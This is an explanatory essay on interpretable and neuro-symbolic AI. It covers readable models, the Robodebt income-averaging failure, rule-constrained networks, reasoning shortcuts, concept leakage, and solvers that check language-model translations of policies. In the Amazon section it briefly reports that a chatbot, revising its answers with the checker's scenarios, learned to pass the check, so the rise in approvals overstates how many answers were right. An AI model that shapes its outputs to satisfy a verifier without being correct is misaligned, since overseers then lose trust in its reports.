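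Larger rankings are less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and rates them like chess players. The EBM was rated 1292, while LightGBM, an opaque model made of many decision trees, was rated 1532. On the usual chess scale, a player rated that far below an opponent loses about four games in five. The EBM's losses were often modest. On average, the best method for a dataset had 14 per cent less error than the EBM and 8 per cent less than LightGBM.

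The gap to the best opaque models has probably grown since then. Both *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and *TabAbax* (2026) report that the top places now belong to tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. These models don't win everywhere, though. In the cardiovascular comparison, one of them was only 0.001 ahead of the EBM and took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

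Models that a person can work through by hand usually predict less accurately. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, two compact rule models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 in AUROC. *XNNTab* (2025) shows that the gap varies by dataset, using a score that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the opaque model XGBoost 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, and a single decision tree scored 0.844. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so developers can't easily tell in advance which readable model will do best.

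Simple curves may be an advantage under distribution shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) trained their additive model and LightGBM without one region of the data, then tested both on that region. Both lost accuracy, but the additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets they compared. However, their model includes every pair of factors, so a table with 20 columns produces 20 curves and 190 surfaces, which few people would read.

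### Why images and text are different

Readable models need columns with a fixed meaning, which pixels lack. If a photograph shifts slightly, the pixel that showed a dog's ear may now show grass. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when the result depends on many factors in combination, as it usually does in images and text. For example, adding up points for each word in "no sign of a fracture" would miss how "no" changes the meaning of the rest.

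A neural network must therefore first turn the pixels or words into something meaningful. Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts, such as "fluid in the lung", before making a decision. Rudin describes another design that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images. For example, it might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. This design was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on. A person can see which parts matched and how much each match counted, but the network still computes the similarity in a way nobody can follow.

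Checking what information a network uses is valuable. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia that had picked up on the word "portable" on some X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the lungs.

### Whether readers catch more errors

A readable rule helps only if people notice what is wrong with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The simplest formula used two factors, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

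The researchers included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom but three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would want.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in design | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices typical of the whole US | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no clear difference |
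| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

People who saw the two-factor formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely when they were right. When the model's price was inflated, they stayed closer to it than people who couldn't see the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a simple warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. A hospital could do the same by flagging unusual patients, or by asking doctors for their own estimate first.

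These results come from amateurs pricing apartments with one kind of model, so they may not apply to doctors who know their patients. The readable formula did help the researchers, who saw the large weight on bathrooms and could design apartments that would fool the model. A readable formula can help people with time to study it find its weak points, even if it may only distract someone who has to decide the next case.

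Newer studies don't show a clear benefit for users either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for rental bikes, and seeing the model's curves had no statistically significant effect on their errors (p = 0.09). *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) looked at explanations of an AI that turns questions into database queries. Participants with the most detailed explanations found them complicated, and those with the least detail were more cautious about accepting the AI's answers. The second study is only indirect evidence, because it tested explanations of a model rather than a readable model, and these observations come from written feedback.

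### Robodebt: a readable rule that was wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a rule can be simple enough for anyone to check and still be wrong for hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

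This works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The yearly total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The rule therefore wrongly assigns $500 of undeclared income to each of the 13 benefit fortnights, $6,500 in all. An expert witness to the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation that stable earnings were unlikely for many people without full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

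The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

The fault was not hard to detect, because the error was consistent and anyone who understood the rule could predict whom it would affect. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and several oversight agencies held inquiries. But the scheme continued until the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission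 into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers had dismissed or ignored warnings for almost five years. That statement comes from those ministers' political opponents, but The New Daily also reports evidence to the inquiry that officials ignored legal advice.

An opaque model would have made it harder for the victims to prove that their debts were false. But even with a readable rule, each of them had to contest a debt separately while the same calculation kept producing new ones. Before sending any notices, the government could have compared a few hundred calculated debts with people's payslips and counted how many were false.

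## Neural networks constrained by explicit rules

A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, model joins a neural network to explicit rules. In a car, the network typically turns a camera image into named facts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and the rules limit or determine what the car may do. The network is needed because a pixel, unlike a column in a table, has no fixed meaning, so nobody can write a braking rule directly over pixels. Developers can join the two parts in several ways, which provide very different guarantees.

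### A penalty for breaking a rule

The simplest method changes only the training. Developers add a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the loss grows when the network's outputs conflict with a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a term of this kind. It treats each output pᵢ as the probability that a statement is true and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

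semantic loss = −ln Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum covers every combination of true and false statements that the rule allows. Within each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones.

Suppose the rule is "never go on red", and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and, independently, 0.3 to going. There are four possible combinations.

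| Red light | Action | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | go | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | no |
| yes | stop | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | yes |
| no | go | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| no | stop | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |

The probabilities of the combinations that break the rule add up to 0.27, and those of the allowed combinations add up to 0.73, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.315. Developers multiply this by a weight they choose and add it to the ordinary loss.

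The penalty doesn't determine how the network resolves the conflict. Lowering the probability of "go" from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.094, but so does lowering the probability of a red light from 0.9 to 0.3. The second change makes the network worse at detecting red lights, and only labelled examples can discourage it.

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on networks that had to find the shortest path through a small grid with some connections missing. The penalty raised the share of answers that were valid paths between the two end points from 7 to 70 per cent, and the share of completely correct answers from 6 to 29 per cent. On a second task, ranking types of sushi by a person's taste, valid rankings rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Even so, 30 per cent of the paths and 45 per cent of the rankings were still invalid. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing prevents the finished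 network from breaking the rule.

### Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

An output layer can enforce the rule on every answer, for example by setting the probability of each forbidden combination to zero and rescaling the others so that they add up to 1. In the traffic example, the layer removes the 0.27 and divides the other three probabilities by 0.73. The probability of going then falls from 0.3 to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hybrid models, cites a layer called CCN+ that makes all outputs comply with the rules.

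A safety shield constrains a neural network's actions. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, 2024) explain that a shield can go after the network, where it checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones, or before it, where it removes unsafe actions from the list the network can choose from.

The guarantee holds even under distribution shift, but it covers only the facts as the network predicts them. If the network gives a real red light a probability of 0.05, the layer will let the car go. The rule must also be right, because an output layer could have perfectly enforced a flawed rule such as Robodebt's income averaging.

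### Logic programs over a network's outputs

Rules in an output layer exclude some of the network's answers. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name, in which the rules are instead used to derive the answer. The network's outputs enter a logic program as facts with probabilities.

In the standard example, the system adds two handwritten digits. For each image, the network assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits, and it adds up the probabilities of all pairs that give the same sum. Suppose the first image is a 3 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1.

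- The sum is 7 (3 + 4) with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- The sum is 12 (3 + 9 or 8 + 4) with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26.
- The sum is 17 (8 + 9) with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The training examples are labelled only with the sum. If the label is 7, training adjusts the network's weights to make 7 more probable, which here means raising the probabilities of 3 and 4. The network can thus learn to recognise digits even though no individual image is labelled.

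*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this program with a neural network that predicts the sum directly from the images. The figures are percentages of correct sums on new images.

| Numbers to add | Training examples | Neural network alone | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| One digit each | 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |
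| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3 | 87.2 |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce, because the plain network has to learn addition from the examples. DeepProbLog's result with 300 examples varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A digit network trained on one-digit sums got 93.4 per cent of sums right in the two-digit program without further training. When the researchers replaced 60 per cent of the labels with random sums, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9 per cent, compared with 52.7 for the plain network. All these results depend on having a complete and correct rule, which most medical diagnoses lack.

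### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then computes its decision from those alone, usually with a weighted sum learned from data. A chest X-ray model might predict "fluid in the lung" and "enlarged heart" and add up points for each. A doctor can read the weights, correct a concept the network got wrong, and see how the decision changes. However, developers need at least some training images labelled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis.

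In all four methods, the accuracy of the named facts is only encouraged.

| Method | Guaranteed | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | Nothing once training is over | Answers that obey the rule |
| Output layer or shield | Answers obey the rule, given the reported facts | Correct facts |
| DeepProbLog | Answers follow from the program, given the reported facts | Correct facts |
| Concept bottleneck | The decision follows from the concept scores by a readable rule | Scores that mean what their names suggest |

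### Reasoning shortcuts

A hybrid model can satisfy its rules and still misidentify the concepts in them, a problem researchers call a reasoning shortcut. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network is trained on images labelled only with the correct action. A network that systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights stops in the same cases as a correct one, so neither the training loss nor a test of the car's actions can reveal the mistake.

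The developers then reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops, unnecessarily |
| Neither | Neither | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |

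An output layer would not save the pedestrian, because the rules allow driving on given what the network reports. A mathematical proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would not help either, since it would cover only pedestrians that the network reports. The car's explanations would mislead people even before the rule changed, because when it stopped for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason.

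More training data sometimes removes a shortcut. Suppose a network learns to add digits from images with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could label the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes this shortcut, because the network can then fit all four sums only by labelling every digit correctly. But no amount of data labelled "stop" or "go" can train a network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights if the rule treats them alike.

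Developers can check for this danger before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a set of tests with a program that counts the mappings from true to predicted concepts that give the right answer for every training example. If there is more than one, a shortcut exists. For the rule that three bits must all be 1, the program counted 6 mappings, even with every possible example in the training set. For the rule that an odd number of the bits must be 1, it counted 24 mappings with every possible example and 192 with only one. The count doesn't show which mapping a network will learn.

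Networks learn shortcuts in practice. In one rsbench task, the program adds two digits, and the digits in each training pair are either both even or both odd. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits. Testing only the sums would not have shown that the network failed to recognise the digits.

Some shortcuts let a network satisfy a rule without learning the task. In an experiment from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the network received three images of digits and the rule that the third digit was the sum of the first two. It learned to label every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is a valid sum. The researchers then added a term that rewards using a variety of digits. The network still labeled every image as 0 when the term had a small weight, and it consistently learned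 the right digits only when the weight was four times as large.

### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. Another DeepProbLog experiment trained two networks to classify two coins as heads or tails, using images labelled only "same" or "different". Only 11 of 100 runs found the expected solution, while 33 found a different one that fitted the labels just as well, such as one with heads and tails swapped. Adding ten images in which one coin was also labelled heads or tails raised the success rate to 92 per cent.

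Road scenes are much harder to label thoroughly. BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images used to study shortcuts, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about 2.1 million combinations (2²¹). The 16,082 training images cover less than 1 per cent of these combinations, though many never occur. Marconato and colleagues warn that a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

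*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses far fewer labels. The network stores a typical example, or prototype, of each concept, computed from a few labelled images, and classifies new images by their distance from the prototypes. This significantly improved the concepts the network learned on BDD-OIA. It works less well if images of the same concept don't resemble each other. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changes how the rules connect to the network, by encoding rules and prohibitions in a single matrix. Takemura and Inoue found that such design choices play a critical part in reducing shortcuts.

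None of these methods is a complete solution for driving. The August 2026 version of Marconato and colleagues' overview lists ten kinds of remedy. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts.

A shortcut that can't be removed may still be detectable. A method called *bears* trains several networks to give the right actions while encouraging them to use different concepts. One network may take pedestrians for red lights and another may do the reverse, but all of them must recognise green lights correctly. Where the networks disagree, their average confidence drops, so the user can see which concepts not to trust. Five to ten networks are usually enough. Developers can then focus their labelling on those concepts, which works better than relying on an ordinary hybrid's own uncertainty.

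Ordinary hybrids are poor at signalling their own shortcuts because most treat concepts as independent. Suppose a network detects a hazard but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, independence implies a 25 per cent chance that neither is present, and so a 25 per cent probability of "go". Because the correct label is "stop", training pushes the network towards certainty about one concept, even if it is the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the independence assumption prevents models from representing this kind of uncertainty correctly. A newer method, NeSyDM, drops the assumption and needs only one network. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on *bears* in calibration.

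### Information that leaks past the named concepts

Even when the concepts in a concept bottleneck are accurate, their scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts, because each score is usually a number between 0 and 1 and its decimals can vary for other reasons. Suppose a network gives "fluid in the lung" a score of 0.93 if the X-ray comes from a portable machine and 0.91 if it doesn't. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to predict that patients with portable X-rays are sicker. The doctor would see a sensible rule about fluid and not know that the type of machine affected the decision.

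Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(predicted concept; outcome) > I(true concept; outcome)

A predicted concept can also contain information about other concepts. Some designs let the final step use a second, unnamed description of the image, which bypasses the bottleneck.

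*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't lower accuracy. The paper tests for it by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predictions must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they are unrelated to the outcome, and retrains the model. If the model is still accurate, it is getting the information in some other way. The other test replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which lowers accuracy if the model relied on leaked information. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly. A doctor who corrects a concept in a model that leaks could make the diagnosis worse.

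A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information about the outcome the concepts carried in four designs. The basic concept bottleneck scored 0.05, two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10, and ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in those concepts. Each score also comes from a single training run.

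Developers can limit leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no before the final step, as "hard" concept bottlenecks do. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the choice of concepts limits how far a model can be both accurate and interpretable. If the list leaves out a concept that matters for the diagnosis, a model without leakage can't compensate for the omission. In a critical decision, it is safer to add the missing concept to the list, where a doctor can see it, than to allow leakage.

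### Hybrids and plain networks after a change of rule

The rsbench tests include a version of the ambulance problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on computer-generated traffic scenes with the ordinary traffic rules, then tested them with rules that let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. Logic Tensor Networks are hybrids that use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. CLIP is a network pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. The figures are F1 scores averaged over ten training runs.

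| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Model built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The plain network was the most accurate under the ordinary rules but lost half its score when the rules changed. Both hybrids lost less, as their designers had hoped. But the model built on CLIP did best under the new rules, although it contains no explicit rules. The concept bottleneck was the most accurate on concepts because it had about 700 images with concept labels, but it was the least accurate on actions, probably because a weighted sum is too simple to represent traffic rules.

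The ranking also depends on the task. DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums of even or odd digits, compared with 0.62 for the CLIP model, but the CLIP model led by 0.99 to 0.87 on a puzzle about patterns of coloured shapes. Explicit rules therefore don't reliably protect against distribution shift, and better pretrained perception can matter more. These are small artificial tasks, though, and the models are from 2024 or earlier.

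### The dispute over public investment

The largest public programme on hybrid models in the sources is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs to build autonomous systems that people can trust. According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), some teams develop the algorithms, others work out how to collect evidence that the algorithms are correct, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tests the results. The work is to begin in game environments and end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise. The announcement gives plans but no measurements, so it can't show whether the approach works.

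In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the US think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that the government should spend much more. He proposes $1.5 billion over five years for hybrids in safety-critical uses, $200 million of it in the first year, and a further $80 million to $100 million for a separate research institute. His main argument is that engineers can guarantee how aircraft and medical devices perform, but not how learned models do. He quotes the US National Academies, which consider the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 per cent safety "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

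Carchidi also states the opposing view, that hybrids are immature and unproven while learned models have been improving since 2022 and will reach the required standard in time. The CLIP result gives this view some support, because a better pretrained network handled the new rules without any explicit logic. But higher accuracy didn't always come with higher reliability in Princeton's tracker.

Part of Carchidi's evidence comes from a block-stacking puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems but only 23.6 per cent of those that needed at least 20 steps, while a conventional planning program solved them all. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. The planner also received each puzzle in a formal language and contained no neural network. Its perfect score shows what symbolic methods can do once the facts are known,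 but a car or an X-ray system must first establish the facts, which is harder.

The same difficulty weakens the argument about guarantees. If a car's hybrid system has perfect rules but its network misses one red light in 1,000, the rules won't stop the car from driving through that light. The gap that the National Academies describe remains, because the network that detects the light learned from statistics. Hybrids can remove errors of reasoning and make some errors of perception easier to find, but they can't guarantee that perception is correct.

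The safety record of driverless taxis doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers whole vehicles whose software may already mix learned and hand-written parts. According to Renkhoff and colleagues, the computer scientist Henry Kautz claims that most autonomous vehicles already use a type of hybrid, but he doesn't name any.

Carchidi accepts that hybrids could fail. He sees public funding for hybrids as a hedge that would add to private spending on machine learning without replacing it, and points out that neural networks also received public funds in the 1980s, when they seemed unlikely to succeed. This is a better argument than the one about guarantees, because a hedge can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. It would be more convincing if some of the money went to direct comparisons. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods are only partly sufficient for testing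 hybrids. A useful test would give a hybrid and a large pretrained model the same driving task, check their concepts against labels, and then change the rules.

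## Language models checked by solvers and proof checkers

In a benefits office or an insurance company, much of the information needed for a decision is already written down. A language model can translate the policy and the case into logic, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, can do the reasoning. Unlike rules built into a network, the logic stays outside the model, where people can inspect it. Unless its own code has bugs, the solver makes no errors of inference. But it doesn't check whether the translation matches the original policy and case, so a translation error can lead to a wrong decision.

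### A benefit rule translated twice

Suppose people qualify for housing support if they earn less than $1,500 a month, but full-time students do not qualify unless they have a dependent child. An applicant studies full time, earns $900 a month and has a young daughter. The system handles her claim in three steps:

1. The language model turns the policy into a logical rule and the application into facts: income = 900, student = true, child = true.
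2. The solver tests whether a conclusion follows from the rule and the facts.
3. The system returns the decision, along with the rules and facts that led to it.

A correct translation of the policy is

qualifies ⇔ (income < 1500) and (not student or child)

To test whether "qualifies" follows, the solver adds the opposite, "does not qualify", and searches for a way to make all the statements true at once. None exists, because the applicant has a low enough income and a child, and the rule then makes "qualifies" true, which contradicts the added statement. "Qualifies" therefore follows, and she gets the support.

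Now suppose the language model drops the exception for parents:

qualifies ⇔ (income < 1500) and (not student)

From the same facts, the solver proves that she does not qualify. This inference is as valid as the first, but the decision is wrong. The error is also silent, because the system reports a proof and explains that full-time students don't qualify, a rule that a busy caseworker will recognise from the policy.

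The solver can also show that the facts aren't enough to answer the question. If the application doesn't mention children, the correct rule allows both outcomes, and the solver can produce a scenario for each. The two scenarios differ in whether the applicant has a child, so the caseworker knows what to ask.

### Amazon's checks on policy answers

Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, established this division of labour between language model and solver. LINC sampled several translations and took a majority vote over the solver's results, while Logic-LM had the model revise its own translations. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, point out that these systems and their successors accepted the solver's answer to a formal problem without checking whether the source text supported the problem's premises.

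Amazon sells a newer system, Automated Reasoning checks, which businesses use to test a chatbot's answers against their policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The system translates the policy into formal rules once, in advance, so that experts can correct the rules before anyone relies on them. Three language models then translate each answer separately. The system approves the answer only if the three translations agree and the solver proves that the answer follows from the policy.

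In one of their examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says that this isn't enough. With the 40 per cent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells credit worth $15 for $9. Using credit lowers the discount to 25 per cent, yet the total falls to $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver found this cheaper option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted the chatbot's answer.

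An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of them correct, and ran it three times on each answer. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. No expert had corrected the translated policies. The comparison includes a language model that judged the answers directly, without using formal logic.

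| Method | Wrong answers among those approved | Correct answers not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 85.1% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 72.0% |
| LINC | 1 of 76 (1.3%) | 93.4% |
| Logic-LM | 33 of 243 (13.6%) | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 49 of 671 (7.3%) | 45.0% |

Amazon's headline figure is a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, based on 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, including those where the system approved nothing. An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention and report the share of correct answers approved alongside it. A customer who has just received an approved answer needs the error rate among the 179 approvals, which is 5.6 per cent.

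The table is only modest evidence that the solver works better than a language model as judge. Answers approved by Amazon's system were wrong about as often (5.6 per cent) as those approved by the judge (7.3 per cent), and the difference could easily be chance. The judge also approved more than three times as many correct answers. Amazon's system did approve a smaller share of the wrong answers, 1.8 per cent compared with 8.8, but a judge that approved answers as rarely might do the same.

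Correcting the translated policy by hand helped more. In a small study of an airline's refund policy, the system using the uncorrected version approved 13 answers, two of them wrong, and failed to approve 33 of the 44 correct answers. After experts spent several hours correcting the policy, the system approved 20 answers, all of them right, and missed 24. Finding no errors in 20 approvals is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent, and the experts had run some of the test questions while making corrections.

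The airline study also includes a real case of a mishandled exception. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model translated both passages as strict rules, so they contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding. The solver reported the contradiction and the two rules responsible. If the translation had left out denied boarding, as in the housing example, there would have been no contradiction to find.

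When the system doesn't approve an answer, a chatbot can use the solver's scenarios to revise it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But the same system that supplied the scenarios also checked the revised answers, so the increase shows that the chatbot learned to pass the check and is weaker evidence of how many newly approved answers were right.

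### Controlling which premises enter the logic

A language model can also spoil a proof by writing the conclusion into the premises. If it lists "qualifies" among the facts about a housing applicant, the solver will derive that she qualifies. To prevent this, CPUNeSy divides the vocabulary into terms the model may state as facts, such as income or student status, and terms that only a rule can establish, such as "qualifies". A gate rejects any proposed fact that uses a term from the second group.

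The gate also checks facts and rules against the source text. In most tests, the system answered only if two separate readings of the case led to the same result. An ordinary program then applied the rules, and each answer could include a record of the premises behind it.

Li and colleagues tested the restricted vocabulary on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. With an unrestricted vocabulary, two readings agreed on 235 answers, but 9 of those were wrong, and some of the errors came from stating the conclusion as a premise. With the restricted vocabulary, none of 233 answers was wrong, which puts the error rate below 1.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In these runs the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. The researchers later tested an enforced version on recorded data, and it blocked all 120 planted conclusions.

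In the other tests, the model extracted values from a patient's note for a medical calculation or decided whether a contract supported a statement.

| Task and model | Condition for answering | Wrong among answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, DeepSeek | One reading | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Medical, DeepSeek | Two readings agree | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| Medical, Seed | One reading | 10.6% | 11.9% |
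| Medical, Seed | Two readings agree | 7.1% | 22.0% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | Two readings agree | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | Two readings agree and facts pass a recheck | 11.3% | 20.1% |

Requiring agreement halved DeepSeek's error rate on the medical questions, but the system then declined a third of them. The declined questions were harder. When the researchers let DeepSeek answer them without the solver, it got 71 of 367 (19 per cent) wrong, about four times the error rate of the answers that had passed. A hospital could therefore focus its staff's time on the declined cases.

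In the contract test, a language model also compared each fact with the document again to catch consistent misreadings, which checking for agreement misses. This recheck removed a quarter of the remaining wrong answers but also withheld 51 correct ones. With the model Seed, it removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers and withheld 14 correct ones. Li and colleagues note that the rechecking model can share the first model's bias.

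Most of the gain in accuracy came from the solver. On the legal questions, a single reading followed by the solver got 98.8 per cent right, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best method without a solver. Adding the controls lowered this to 97.1 per cent, because a declined question counts as an error. But with DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat their misreadings, the full system did 7.9 percentage points worse on these questions than the same models without a solver.

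### Translations that err towards strictness

Security engineers often worry more about translating a policy too loosely than too strictly. If a company translates "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" too loosely, attackers may get in, whereas a translation that is too strict will turn away some legitimate requests, which is usually less serious.

Acar and Goldweber (2026) use this asymmetry in *Safe Autoformalization*. A language model writes several candidate translations of the policy. One might accept any valid credential, while another might also demand a signed token for payments. A solver then ranks the candidates by strictness, which doesn't require interpreting the policy. The system starts from a strict candidate that satisfies the policy, and a language model checks whether the extra requests that the next looser candidate would admit also comply. If they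 do, the system moves to the looser candidate and repeats the check; otherwise it stops.

A mistaken "no" leaves a rule that is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce, so only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through. The question is about a small, explicit difference between two formulas.

On 20 Amazon cloud-security policies, experts judged all of the method's choices safe. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases. The same language model, judging each candidate as a whole without the ranking, also chose an unsafe one in 25 per cent of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30 per cent. The ranking therefore seems to matter more than the model. Among 152 further policies, the researchers confirmed that the method had made three unsafe choices, but there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

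This approach suits a firewall better than a benefits office, where errors in either direction can harm people. A rule that is too strict denies support to someone entitled to it, and one that is too loose creates an overpayment that the office may later try to recover.

### Giving a validated model the final decision

Engineers can check a proposal against well-tested physics, an advantage that benefit law lacks. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit, and a validated physical model determines the final decision. A high score on one criterion can't compensate for breaking a limit on another.

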